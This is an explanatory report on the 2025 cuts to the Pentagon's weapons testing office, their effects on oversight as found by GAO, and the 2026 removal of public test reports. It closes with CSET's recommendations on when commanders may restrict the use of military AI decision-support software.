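On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant and non-essential functions for slowing the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a staff of 94 before the order, which left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.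 Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects. Its table of authorised civilian posts totals 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to about four when some posts were restored.

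The ratio understates the loss. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee programmes in fields where they lacked expertise. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, though the audit does not link the cuts to a particular failure.

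Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Amy Henninger became director in March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. In a letter to Hegseth that August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked him to reverse the cuts. According to the letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster development route were on the oversight list in February. Test office staff were concerned that the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests. New software often needs to be developed quickly, so the route could create a serious gap in testing.

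The public can also see less of the results now. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to the watchdog group POGO. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a military access card. An official said enemies could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

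That concern is reasonable, because a list of known faults would help an enemy find weaknesses faster. But the law requires an unclassified annual report, and the office can already put the most sensitive findings in a classified version. Hiding old reports also does little now that POGO has republished them. Meanwhile, outsiders lose one of the few ways to check whether the promised testing took place.

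### When to restrict the software

Testing can't cover every condition, so commanders also need rules for when to use the software. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that they decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a decision-support system. Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. Units should renew their certification regularly and record software faults and user mistakes.

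The report cautions that AI tends to fail in settings that differ from its training data, and that deception can skew the data it receives. It adds, as Steinberg also argued, that predictions based on physics are more dependable than predictions of what people will do. A commander could therefore let the warships' agent predict where a contact will be in ten minutes but require an officer to judge whether the contact intends to attack.

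Restrictions based on current conditions are harder to get right. A rule to stop using the agent when GPS is jammed would let an enemy switch the agent off by jamming GPS. A rule to stop when someone is spoofing positions works only if the crew notices the spoofing. Commanders can avoid both problems by basing restrictions on things the enemy doesn't control, such as the task and the harm a mistake would cause. They might let the agent direct a patrol aircraft at any time, since a wasted flight does little harm, but never accept its identification of a target as the only grounds for firing.
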